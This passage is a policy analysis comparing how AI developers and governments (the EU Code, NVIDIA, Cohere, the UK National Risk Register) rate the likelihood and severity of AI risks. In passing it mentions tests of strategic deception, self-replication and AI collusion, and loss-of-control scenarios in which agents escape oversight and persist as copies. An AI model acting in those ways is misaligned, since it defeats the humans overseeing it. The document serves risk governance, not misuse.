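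The estimate still affects the decision, because signatories must consider their risk analysis, which includes the estimate, when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also add a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do. A provider whose matrix rated a risk "likely" and "critical" would have to explain why that risk was acceptable, even if the model was below its tier.

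A provider could also use a matrix to decide whether some risks are acceptable. For systemic risks other than the four on the Code's standard list, it may use other acceptance criteria if capability tiers do not suit the risk. For example, a provider worried about sudden economic disruption might find no single capability to test for. It could then set a limit on a likelihood-severity matrix, as long as it justified the choice.

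Developers following the Code also assess whether the *overall* systemic risk is acceptable, which a grid of separate risks does not show. METR lists several possible approaches. One is to set a fixed limit on the probability of a bad outcome, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Another, from NIST's playbook, is to multiply or otherwise combine likelihood and severity. The Code does not specify which approach to use.

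### What the AI Office gets to see

Before putting a model on the market, signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Under Measure 7.2, the report contains a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, including the safety margins, and describes the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also explains how the signatory decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

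Under Measure 7.3, the report's evidence includes the risk estimates and their justification, the results of risk modelling, and the assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model. The report also compares the risks after safeguards with the risks from a model whose full abilities testers have drawn out, much as an ordinary risk register compares residual with inherent risk. The provider also supplies all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Small and medium-sized firms may give less detail.

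An official who reads "unlikely" in a Model Report can therefore look for the reasons behind it, but the public usually cannot. Under METR's template, a company promises to publish only summaries, and only as necessary, so outsiders may never learn whether the company used a matrix.

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year, until its powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to have met the substance of its chapters in another way. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI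 Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices align with the Code.

In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Asking this is a useful way to test a likelihood rating. If a company rates an event "unlikely" and it then happens twice in a summer, the company should raise the rating or explain why not.

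Checking the ratings is harder. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, and they mention computing power and test results. An outside laboratory can rerun a test to see whether it gets the same score, but it has no comparable way to check a judgement that a large cyberattack is "unlikely".

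### NVIDIA's scores from 1 to 64

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published policies. The exceptions were those of the chip designer NVIDIA, the business AI company Cohere and the South Korean internet company Naver. NVIDIA and Cohere rate likelihood and severity instead. In December 2025, METR's index of these policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had no "last updated" entry for either company.

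NVIDIA's document is by Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, and has applied since August 2025. NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, but the document explains how the company would assess one. It requires a score for each hazard and does not use a grid:

risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Engineers may recognise the pattern from failure mode and effects analysis, which also multiplies three ratings, one of them for how hard a fault is to detect. NVIDIA builds its three factors from five smaller ratings:

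| Factor | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Severity | Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| | Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Observability | Detectability | Easy to detect 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent 2 |
| | Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The two severity ratings are added together, as are the two observability ratings. Each factor then ranges from 1 to 4, and the total from 1 to 64. Despite the name, a high observability score means that a hazard is *difficult* to observe.

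For example, a customer-service model might reveal one customer's personal data to another. Suppose the team rates the probability low (2). The damage is permanent (2) because nobody can take the data back, and it happens instantly (2), so severity is 4. The leak is hard to detect (1) and occurs at random (2), so observability is 3. The score is 2 × 4 × 3 = 24. If a filter on the model's answers reduces the probability to very low (1), the score halves to 12. If the team also adds an alert that makes leaks easy to detect, observability falls to 2.5 and the score to 10.

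None of the five ratings in NVIDIA's formula measures how many people are hurt or how badly. "Severity" means how long the harm lasts and how fast it arrives. The leak would score 24 whether it exposed one phone number or the medical records of ten million people. A minor risk can also score higher than a catastrophic one. A chatbot that often misstates a shop's opening hours could score 25 if the team rated the errors as frequent, brief, sudden, easy to detect and random. An AI-assisted pandemic with a very low probability could score at most 16, even if every other rating were at its maximum.

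Simkin and colleagues also provide a template for recording risks, using a model that spreads disinformation as the example. The risk score starts at 49 and falls to 5 after NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits how fast people can use the model and adds a hidden watermark to its output. No combination of the published points produces 49, and the nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The three safeguards can lower a score of 48 to 5 only if blocking prompts reduces the frequency from high to very low, and the template includes no evidence that it does.

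Teams can use a repository of hazards that NVIDIA compiled from incident databases, market data and consultations. For frontier models, where past incidents are a poor guide, they add stress tests based on extreme but plausible scenarios. They also use public benchmarks, attacks by human testers and an automated scanner called Garak, which probes language models for known weaknesses.

A separate preliminary assessment, not the hazard score, determines who must approve the model. It rates the model from MR1 to MR5 on its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the model's level. At MR3, engineers document their safeguards and test results, and periodically review them. MR4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit, and MR5 requires approval from an independent committee. A frontier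 model is MR5 because nobody has defined the full range of things it can do.

Ordinary safeguards don't lower the MR level, though restricting the model to a well-tested use can. Engineers use the detailed score more narrowly, to choose safeguards and see how much each one achieves. NVIDIA stores the results in the documentation that accompanies its models.

### Cohere's table of harms

Cohere (2025) rates likelihood and severity in words. Version 1.0 of its framework, from February 2025, contains what the company calls an illustrative assessment of four harms:

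| Harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that summarises CVs contributes to discrimination in hiring | High | High |
| A coding tool introduces security flaws into a company's software | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| A writing assistant produces stories involving child sexual abuse | Low | Very high |
| Someone uses a model to write malware for a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

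Cohere's table lists likelihood and severity in separate columns but does not combine them into a risk level, as a matrix would. It also gives no rule for deciding whether a risk rated high on both is worse than one rated low on one and very high on the other.

Cohere gives better reasons for some ratings than for others. It rates the two malicious uses as unlikely because its customers are businesses, which typically control how staff use their tools. It adds that a consumer chatbot built on the same model would have a different risk profile. Its reason for rating discrimination as "high" is weaker. It cites the large body of research on the subject, but the amount of research on a harm doesn't show how common the harm is. Better evidence would be the share of CV summaries that treated similar candidates differently in a test.

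No rating in the table stops a release. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision, based on tests carried out before launch. The company considers a model acceptable if those tests show no significant regressions from versions already launched. Because this rule only compares a model with its predecessors, a new model with a high likelihood of contributing to discrimination could pass if an earlier one was just as likely to do so.

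Cohere's and NVIDIA's approaches are thus much like the Code's. People rate likelihood and severity to help choose what to work on, but what happens to the model depends on a separate rule.

### A workbook for absolute estimates

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research group, wants scores to have more influence. In 2025 it published a workbook that developers, outside evaluators and regulators can use to assess a general-purpose AI system. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapted it from a technique nuclear engineers use to calculate the probability of each sequence of events that could damage a reactor core.

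That calculation works for a reactor because engineers know roughly how often pumps and valves fail. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system can fail in ways that nobody put on the diagram. The workbook therefore starts from "aspects" of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, and its affordances, such as access to the web or to a company's files. Assessors use these to list hazards systematically, rather than considering only the ones people already talk about.

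They then trace pathways from each aspect to harm in society, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. For each risk, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band and record their evidence and assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system that might gain unauthorised access to sensitive information. The assessors use theoretical models to identify possible routes of attack and tests to find which of them work in practice, and base their estimate on both.

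The bands are deliberately coarse, with steps of about a factor of ten, because few people could defend a claim that a new kind of attack has a 0.3% chance per year rather than 0.6%, though they might be able to defend a range of 0.1% to 1%. Ranges also widen when assessors multiply the estimates for each step in a pathway. If criminals will use a model for 100 to 1,000 attempted break-ins a year, and between 0.1% and 1% of attempts will succeed, the result is anywhere from one success in ten years to ten successes a year, which covers two tenfold bands. To settle on one band, the assessors have to narrow one of the inputs, perhaps by running a better test of the success rate. Assessors who chose "likely" without estimating the inputs might never discover which test was worth running.

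The workbook combines the individual estimates into a report card with aggregated risk levels, which addresses the question of overall risk that a single grid does not answer. Wisakanto and colleagues say that decision-makers should consider the report card alongside other evidence and the organisation's acceptance criteria, so a high result has consequences only if someone has already set a limit. As one possible basis for such a limit, METR points developers to an appendix of the same paper that describes severe outcomes to avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

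The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues aims for absolute estimates of risk, while Simkin and colleagues at NVIDIA value relative levels across models and types of risk. Simkin and colleagues think the exact size of an individual risk is of little use to engineers, because people perceive risks differently. The difference between the two approaches matters most when every option is bad. Relative scores are enough to choose the safer of two models, but they cannot show whether a company should release either. An absolute estimate could, but only if it is roughly right, which is much harder to achieve.

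### Colour zones in the Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a risk management framework in 2025 in which a result leads directly to a decision. A companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), describes how researchers applied the framework to leading models. It covers risks including strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

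For each risk, the researchers test models and place them in a green, yellow or red zone. A "yellow line" gives early warning, and a "red line" marks an intolerable level. Models in the green zone can be used routinely with monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone require suspending development, deployment or both.

Although the colours look like those on a matrix, a model's zone in these tests depends mainly on what it did, for instance whether it managed to copy itself to another machine. The researchers do not have to estimate how often that would happen in the world or how much damage it would do. The line between yellow and red therefore works more like a capability threshold than a boundary between cells on a grid. This also explains how a colour can trigger a firm action, since two laboratories are more likely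 to agree that a model copied itself in a test than that a disaster has a 2% chance of happening.

### What supporters expect from scoring

Even if other rules make most of the decisions, one argument for scoring is that it makes developers think about likelihood and severity separately. A developer can report that its model writes working malware without considering how many criminals would use it, whether they already have equally good tools, or how much damage they would do. Having to fill in two columns makes those questions difficult to avoid. Cohere's simple table shows the benefit. Cohere explained that it rates malware as unlikely because of its customers' controls, so a customer with weak controls can see that the rating does not apply to it.

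AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes a similar case for the Code and calls its risk modelling and estimation a major advance on current practice. The starting point is low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared developers' frameworks with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and reports a median score of 18%. Few companies state the risk they would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. For this, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gave xAI half marks and gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta no marks.

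Measure 3.4 does not require providers to quantify probability and severity, although AI Frontiers describes the Code's estimates as doing so. A provider can comply with a single adjective. Whether the Code makes developers think about both dimensions therefore depends on how the AI Office interprets "adequate formats" and "state-of-the-art". If it accepted "moderate" with little explanation, the first argument for scoring would be much weaker.

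The other main argument, also made for ordinary risk registers, is that a shared scale lets people compare different kinds of risk. Simkin and colleagues point out that engineers have mature methods for assessing safety and security, but that it is difficult to extend them to other concerns, such as discrimination and privacy, and keep all the results comparable. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a shared scale also lets assessors use different kinds of evidence together. A benchmark score, a report from human attackers and an expert's forecast have no common unit, but assessors can use all three to choose a likelihood band.

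A shared scale also helps when a safeguard reduces one risk and increases another. Suppose a company stores users' conversations for longer to catch more misuse. On NVIDIA's scale, better detection might lower the misuse score from 24 to 20. But storing more conversations makes a leak more likely, which might raise the leak score from 10 to 20. A team that saw both scores would probably look for another safeguard. Without them, the security staff might count the longer storage as an improvement, and the privacy staff might only hear about it later.

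The comparison works only if a point means the same thing for both risks. NVIDIA's points do not guarantee this, since they leave out the size of the harm. The workbook's bands are more likely to meet this condition, because an order of magnitude in likelihood means the same for a cyberattack as for a leak. Severity is still difficult to compare, because with any scale assessors have to decide how many stolen medical records are as bad as one death.

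Comparing companies is harder still because Measure 3.4, like the NIST framework, sets no common bands. For the same kind of cyberattack, one provider could report "moderate" to the AI Office, another a grid in euros and a third a probability distribution, and the Office could not tell from these which model was the most dangerous.

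## National risk registers: AI on and off the matrix

National governments can make every department use the same bands when planning for emergencies. In the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, floods, bank failures and terrorist attacks appear on the same five-by-five matrix. AI is not on it because the UK government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and declines to use a matrix for chronic risks.

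The reasoning is that a likelihood-severity matrix suits sudden emergencies but not slow, spreading risks. On this view, the matrix is sound as long as it is applied to the right kind of risk.

### How the UK scores an emergency

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The register covers 89 "acute" risks, meaning discrete events that need an emergency response. A department or other government body is responsible for each risk and estimates its likelihood and severity. Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the estimates.

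To illustrate the method with an accident that is not in the register, suppose most British pharmacies order their medicines through one AI agent, which starts cancelling orders after a faulty update.

The department responsible for medicines begins by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. Here it might be ten days of shortages across the country, which is much worse than a brief disruption but not a permanent collapse of supply. The government uses the scenario for planning and does not present it as a prediction.

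The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts. Malicious threats get the shorter period because they can change much more quickly, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

Both axes have five bands. The table lists them side by side, although a risk can have any combination of the two scores:

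| Score | Likelihood in the period | Severity | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

If the department puts the chance of the pharmacy failure at 3% in five years, the likelihood score is 3.

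Officials would estimate the likelihood differently if criminals had hijacked the agent. For malicious risks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result into a percentage. The government plots malicious and non-malicious risks on the same axis so that people can compare them, but the comparison is inexact because a 3% chance over two years is about two and a half times as high per year as a 3% chance over five years.

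The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because the government considers all the risks in its assessment relatively unlikely. It therefore covers everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" in the standard vocabulary of British intelligence analysts.

Severity takes more work. Officials score the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions. For the pharmacy failure, the scores might be:

| Dimension | Reason | Score |
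|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 60 deaths from missed medicines | 3 |
| Essential services | Pharmacies and hospitals disrupted nationwide | 4 |
| Economy | £400 million in losses | 3 |
| Behaviour | Panic buying | 2 |
| Security | Some extra police work | 1 |
| Environment | None | 0 |
| International relations | None | 0 |

Officials combine the seven scores into one, and the rating depends on the formula they use. The pharmacy failure would be Limited if they took the average, which is just under 2, and Significant if they took the highest score, which is 4. The 2025 edition gives no formula, but the UK government says in its 2026 guide that the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions drive severity, so the failure would probably be rated closer to Significant.

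The last step is to plot the risk. Both scales are logarithmic, so a rail accident and a pandemic can appear on the same grid. The bands for likelihood and deaths rise about fivefold at each step, and the bands for economic cost rise tenfold.

Officials also give each score a confidence rating, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the score and outside events that could change it. On the page for each risk, lines extending from the plotted point show the uncertainty. If the department thought the chance of a pharmacy failure was between 0.5% and 10%, the horizontal line would cross three of the five likelihood bands. These lines are similar to the error bars that MOD recommends for matrices in general.

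The main matrix hides some of this detail because the UK government, to protect sensitive information, groups certain risks, such as cyber attacks on infrastructure, and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. The Record, a cyber security news outlet, pointed out that the 2023 edition gave the group of cyber attacks a "moderate" severity, even though the worst attack on the electricity grid could cause total grid failure. The government rated that failure "catastrophic" when it appeared as a separate risk.

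### The case for leaving slow risks off

Chronic risks last appeared in the public register in 2020. The government has since removed them from the classified assessment, and therefore from the register. It argues that their "systemic and enduring nature" makes traditional probabilistic assessment less effective.

This argument has some force for AI. The register measures the chance that something will happen at least once in five years, but many harms from AI, such as fraud and biased decisions, are already happening. Their chance of occurring at least once is practically 100%, so they would all go in the top likelihood band, alongside events with a 30% chance, and their likelihood scores would not be informative.

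Severity is no easier to rate, because it depends on the period over which officials count losses. If AI-enabled fraud cost £300 million a year, the loss would be in the "hundreds of millions" band after one year and the "billions" band after five. A flood is easier to rate because it ends, and officials can then add up the damage.

Acute and chronic risks also need different responses. The register helps emergency planners decide how many generators to buy or whom to evacuate. Governments usually respond to chronic risks by changing policy, and an emergency planner can do little about a gradual loss of jobs to automation.

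Scoring is still possible. A department could ask forecasters for the probability that AI-enabled fraud will exceed £5 billion a year by 2030, a question with a definite answer. But the probability would be quite different if the department chose a threshold of £2 billion or £10 billion. The department would also need similar questions for jobs, disinformation and every other harm, and the answers would depend on one another. The government's phrase "less effective" seems about right for this kind of harm.

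### What the government does with chronic risks instead

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, is a separate assessment of 26 chronic risks, including climate change, fraud and plant pests. It has no likelihood or severity bands and no matrix. Officials reviewed the literature on each risk, used workshops and existing scenarios to explore how it might develop, and mapped which risks were likely to affect one another. They tested the evidence with experts inside and outside government.

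The entry on AI covers the current evidence, groups that might be particularly vulnerable, examples of measures already in place and the benefits of acting. It also describes short-term developments, including AI-enabled disinformation that could reduce trust in government and the media, and easier access to AI that could help less skilled attackers. The longer-term uncertainties it describes include how many jobs will be lost and created, and the possibility that an arms race could make international agreement harder.

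A diagram links AI mostly to chronic risks, including organised crime, fraud and the dominance of a few technology companies. It also links AI to two acute risks that do appear on the matrix, because AI could help someone carry out a more sophisticated cyber attack and frontier AI could help design a biological weapon.

The UK government also explains how organisations can use the analysis. A group of staff picks several chronic risks and writes short scenarios in which the risks combine. In the government's example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. Firms try to hire more security staff, but there are too few skilled workers, so many firms remain exposed. The group then works out the consequences over periods that can extend beyond twenty years, and chooses its three most important responses.

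This scenario exercise can reveal problems that a matrix would miss, such as the skills shortage making the ransomware attacks harder to stop. A matrix would show the shortage and the attacks as two separate points, and neither might look alarming.

The analysis is much less useful for setting priorities. A minister who can fund only one programme cannot tell from it whether AI is a more serious risk than plant pests, because both have the same kind of entry. The matrix allows a rough comparison of this kind for acute risks. The government can also update acute risks whenever the evidence changes, but it describes the analysis as a snapshot and plans to publish the next one before the end of the current Parliament. That is a long wait for a technology that changes every few months.

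### AI in the 2026 edition

The UK government published a new edition of the register on 14 July 2026, with 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios. AI itself is still not plotted on the matrix. In the accompanying guide, the government again lists the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk and says it assesses such risks with a separate method.

AI has become more prominent as a cause of other risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. It linked these attacks to the rapid spread and growing sophistication of AI. According to the guide, AI can automate attacks, speed them up and reduce the skill an attacker needs.

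The ratings of the three attacks come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, and those of the two accidental failures from the matrix in the government's guide:

| New risk in 2026 | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
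| Cyber attack on policing infrastructure | 5–25% in two years | Moderate |
| Accidental disruption of data infrastructure | 5–25% in five years | Significant |
| Digital resilience failure | 5–25% in five years | Significant |

In the data infrastructure scenario, a sophisticated attacker breaks into one or more large data centres that many companies share. Recovery takes days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. The "digital resilience failure" is a mass outage like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world.

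Infosecurity Magazine reports that the digital outage has a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and a severity from moderate to catastrophic, a range that covers nine of the matrix's 25 cells. The main grid, however, shows the outage as a number in a single cell, which makes it look as certain as any other risk there.

The new risk of democratic interference includes attacks on election systems, intimidation of candidates and voters, leaks of hacked information and damage to the "online information space". AI could contribute to several of these, and the Chronic Risks Analysis warns about convincing AI-made disinformation. But the register lists the interference itself as the risk, whether or not AI produced the material.

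AI can therefore affect the matrix only through the scores of other risks. At each update, the UK government requires the owner of every acute risk to give evidence of how chronic risks such as AI contribute to it or make it worse. In *National Security*, a written answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) adds that policy makers are encouraged to look for linked and compound risks.

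This rule is sensible, but outsiders can't easily see its effect. The group of cyber attacks on infrastructure was rated Moderate, with a likelihood of 5–25%, in both 2025 and 2026. AI might have made little difference to these attacks, or it might have raised their likelihood from, say, 6% to 24% without moving them out of the band. Averaging across the group could also have hidden a rise in one attack.

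A public warning in November 2026 sounded much more urgent. Britain's cyber chief expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief*. ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) reported that such attacks were "likely". In the register's vocabulary, "likely" means a 55–75% chance, while a 5–25% chance is "highly unlikely".

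Both statements can be correct, because the warning covers any AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure, including a small or unsuccessful one, while the register rates a reasonable worst case. But a water company that read only one of them would get a very different sense of urgency depending on which one it read. A register could avoid this by also giving the likelihood of a moderate attack.

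Severity ratings can also change a great deal when the risk itself has not. The 2025 matrix rated the failure of water infrastructure as Minor. The 2026 matrix rates it as Catastrophic, in the same cell as a pandemic, because officials found on further analysis that the effects on essential services would be much larger than they had expected. Their rating moved four bands for a familiar system with a long history of failures, so a first rating of an AI emergency would have to be treated as very uncertain.

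### Could an AI emergency go on the matrix?

The argument for leaving AI off the matrix depends on AI being a slow risk. Some of its harms are slow, but the hypothetical pharmacy failure would happen in a day and need an emergency response. It fits the government's definition of an acute risk, and every step of the method could be applied to it without difficulty, except that the numbers were invented.

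The government already divides other subjects in this way. Plant pests, animal diseases and terrorism are on the chronic list, and specific outbreaks and attacks are on the matrix. Climate change is classed as chronic, while heatwaves and floods are acute. AI could have a chronic entry for its gradual effects and one or more acute entries for sudden events.

The most discussed candidate is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot easily stop it. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next edition of the register would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review and that the 2025 edition mentions AI as a chronic risk, but did not say whether the next edition would include loss of control. He added that the Department for Science,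 Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which covers risks to security, defence, the economy and society, including loss of control.

The government therefore lists loss of control on a register, but not on the national one. The answer gave no likelihood or severity for it and did not say whether the department uses a matrix. A hospital or electricity company that uses the National Risk Register to plan for emergencies will find nothing in the register's matrix about losing control of an AI system.

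One good defence of the current approach is that emergency planners often do not need to know the cause of an emergency. The UK government chooses a representative set of risks, rather than trying to list every one, and prepares for consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm, a hostile state or an AI agent has cut off the electricity. If the existing scenarios already cover the consequences, an entry for AI would add little.

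The government's later statements weaken this defence. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are set up to handle, and that the response would need new expertise. A generator would still help the hospital, but, unlike after a storm, someone would also have to find the agents, cut off their access and make sure that no copies were still running.

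Such an incident would be hard to score with officials' existing methods. For accidents, they rely on data and modelling, but there is little data on major incidents with AI agents. For attacks, they assess intent, capability and vulnerability. An agent that has escaped its operators' control fits neither method well, because it may cause harm without any human attacker and still work around defences. Officials could perhaps assess its capability and the vulnerability of its targets, though intent would be harder to judge. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests what models can do, and security tests show how vulnerable the targets are.

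They would also have to choose a two-year or five-year period for the estimate. The government uses two years for malicious acts because those threats change quickly, and AI does too. A five-year estimate made in 2026 would have to cover systems that nobody has built yet.

The Cabinet Office also plans to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses with AI, and to consider loss of control as part of new cyber security legislation. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so a few years of reports could give officials data for estimating likelihood.

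### Scoring AI in Australia and other assessments

Researchers in Australia have applied the British risk assessment method to AI, which the UK government declines to do. They asked 64 experts in AI and governance to assess five national-scale threats, including AI agents taking unreliable actions on behalf of their users, according to The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025). The researchers concluded that general-purpose AI poses risks to national security and that current measures against them are inadequate.

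This was a research project, not an official register, and it was meant to influence a current policy debate. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until the government had checked which risks existing regulators could handle. Scoring suited the project's purpose because it let the researchers compare AI threats and ask which regulator was responsible for each.

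The project shows that experts can complete the UK's assessment for AI threats described as specific scenarios, but it does not show that their ratings were accurate. Experts assessed a wider set of AI harms in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. "Catastrophic" meant harm on the scale of a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A small part of that harm could put a risk in the UK's top severity band if it happened in the UK.

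Ireland's government has instead written a separate assessment for one part of the problem. NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the cyber security risks that arise when public bodies use trained AI models, and officials will use it to revise their guidance. The narrow scope makes assessment easier because a public body knows which models it runs and what data they can reach, whereas the owner of a national risk called "AI" would have to consider everyone's models. But the assessment will not cover an attack by someone else's AI on a private power company.

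### What reviewers found, and how the government replied

Before Covid-19, the UK government had long rated a pandemic among the most serious risks to the country, so the risk was in roughly the right place on the register's matrix. The country was still less prepared than it should have been, as the minister responsible acknowledged in the foreword to the register's 2025 edition.

One reason was that until 2023 the register based its rating on a reasonable worst case of an illness like influenza. Officials assumed that a plan for influenza would also work, to a considerable extent, for other airborne diseases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, criticised this dependence on a single scenario and recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each type of risk.

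The government has accepted much of this. It now uses several scenarios for a single risk when they would have substantially different effects or need different plans, and it reassesses risks more often. The 2026 edition rates its pandemic scenario, an unknown "disease X" that makes up to half the population ill, as Catastrophic in severity and 5–25% likely.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from the academy's review of the classified assessment, also recommends building scenarios. The academy values them for exploring uncertainty and understanding a risk's broad effects, uses that go beyond scoring.

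Some reviewers were more concerned about risks left off the matrix. In 2021, a House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the UK system's secrecy and called for better preparation for extreme risks. The government now describes the register as "transparent by default", although it still averages the ratings of the most sensitive risks and keeps the full assessment classified.

The researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson criticized national risk assessments more broadly in 2023. They found that the assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks, those that could kill a large part of humanity. They also showed that a risk's rank can depend on assumptions that governments rarely explain, such as how far ahead to look, which scenario to choose and how much to discount future harm.

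The UK register's method excludes highly unlikely variations of a risk before scoring, so an AI catastrophe that officials considered very improbable could be removed at the first step, however many people it might kill. If it were kept, it would score 5 for severity, the same as an accident that killed 1,100 people. Because of the register's time horizon, officials who thought a serious loss of control was unlikely before 2029 but quite likely by 2035 would give it a low likelihood score today, and planners could not tell from the register that the risk was growing.

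The Chronic Risks Analysis exists partly to cover longer horizons, extending decades ahead, but it has no ratings, so it cannot show how fast a risk is growing either. The government could fill this gap without a new method by publishing two likelihoods for a sudden AI emergency, one for the next two years and one for the next ten, with the uncertainty lines it already draws for other risks.

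## The case for capability thresholds in place of risk scores

Leading AI developers rarely publish likelihoods for AI emergencies either. Their frontier AI frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company has to add safeguards before releasing the model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI places these risks on a likelihood-severity matrix. Google and Measure 4.1 of the EU Code also set triggers by capability.

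The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies, makes the industry's case in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The report describes two kinds of threshold. An "enabling capability threshold" is an ability that could lead to extreme harm if a company released the model without extra safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" is the standard that a model with that ability must meet, with its safeguards in place, before the company releases it or trains it further.

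The argument for capability thresholds has four premises: developers can test what a model can do before they release it, they cannot measure the likelihood of a harm that has never happened, capability is a good enough guide to risk, and a company can decide in advance which safeguards each capability requires. If all four are true, a test result is a better trigger for safeguards than a guess about probability.

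### Severity decides which harms count

Severity matters mainly when a company first chooses which harms its framework will cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The UK register's top severity band starts much lower, at just over 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds.

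OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm and a way to test for the capability. The harm must be severe, impossible to cause with older tools (those of about 2021, for example), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

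Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its severity threshold in words. It covers the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

Likelihood has little influence on which harms a framework covers. The Frontier Model Forum says a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, so a plausible route to catastrophe is enough for inclusion. Severity matters less once a harm is included. OpenAI does not score each risk for severity. It has two levels, High and Critical, and the Critical level for biology partly reflects a worse outcome (millions of deaths).

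A capability threshold is of little use if the capability cannot be tested. OpenAI requires that capabilities be testable, and it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a secondary list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Experts could still have rated that risk by judgement on a matrix.

### Testing a model before release

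A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

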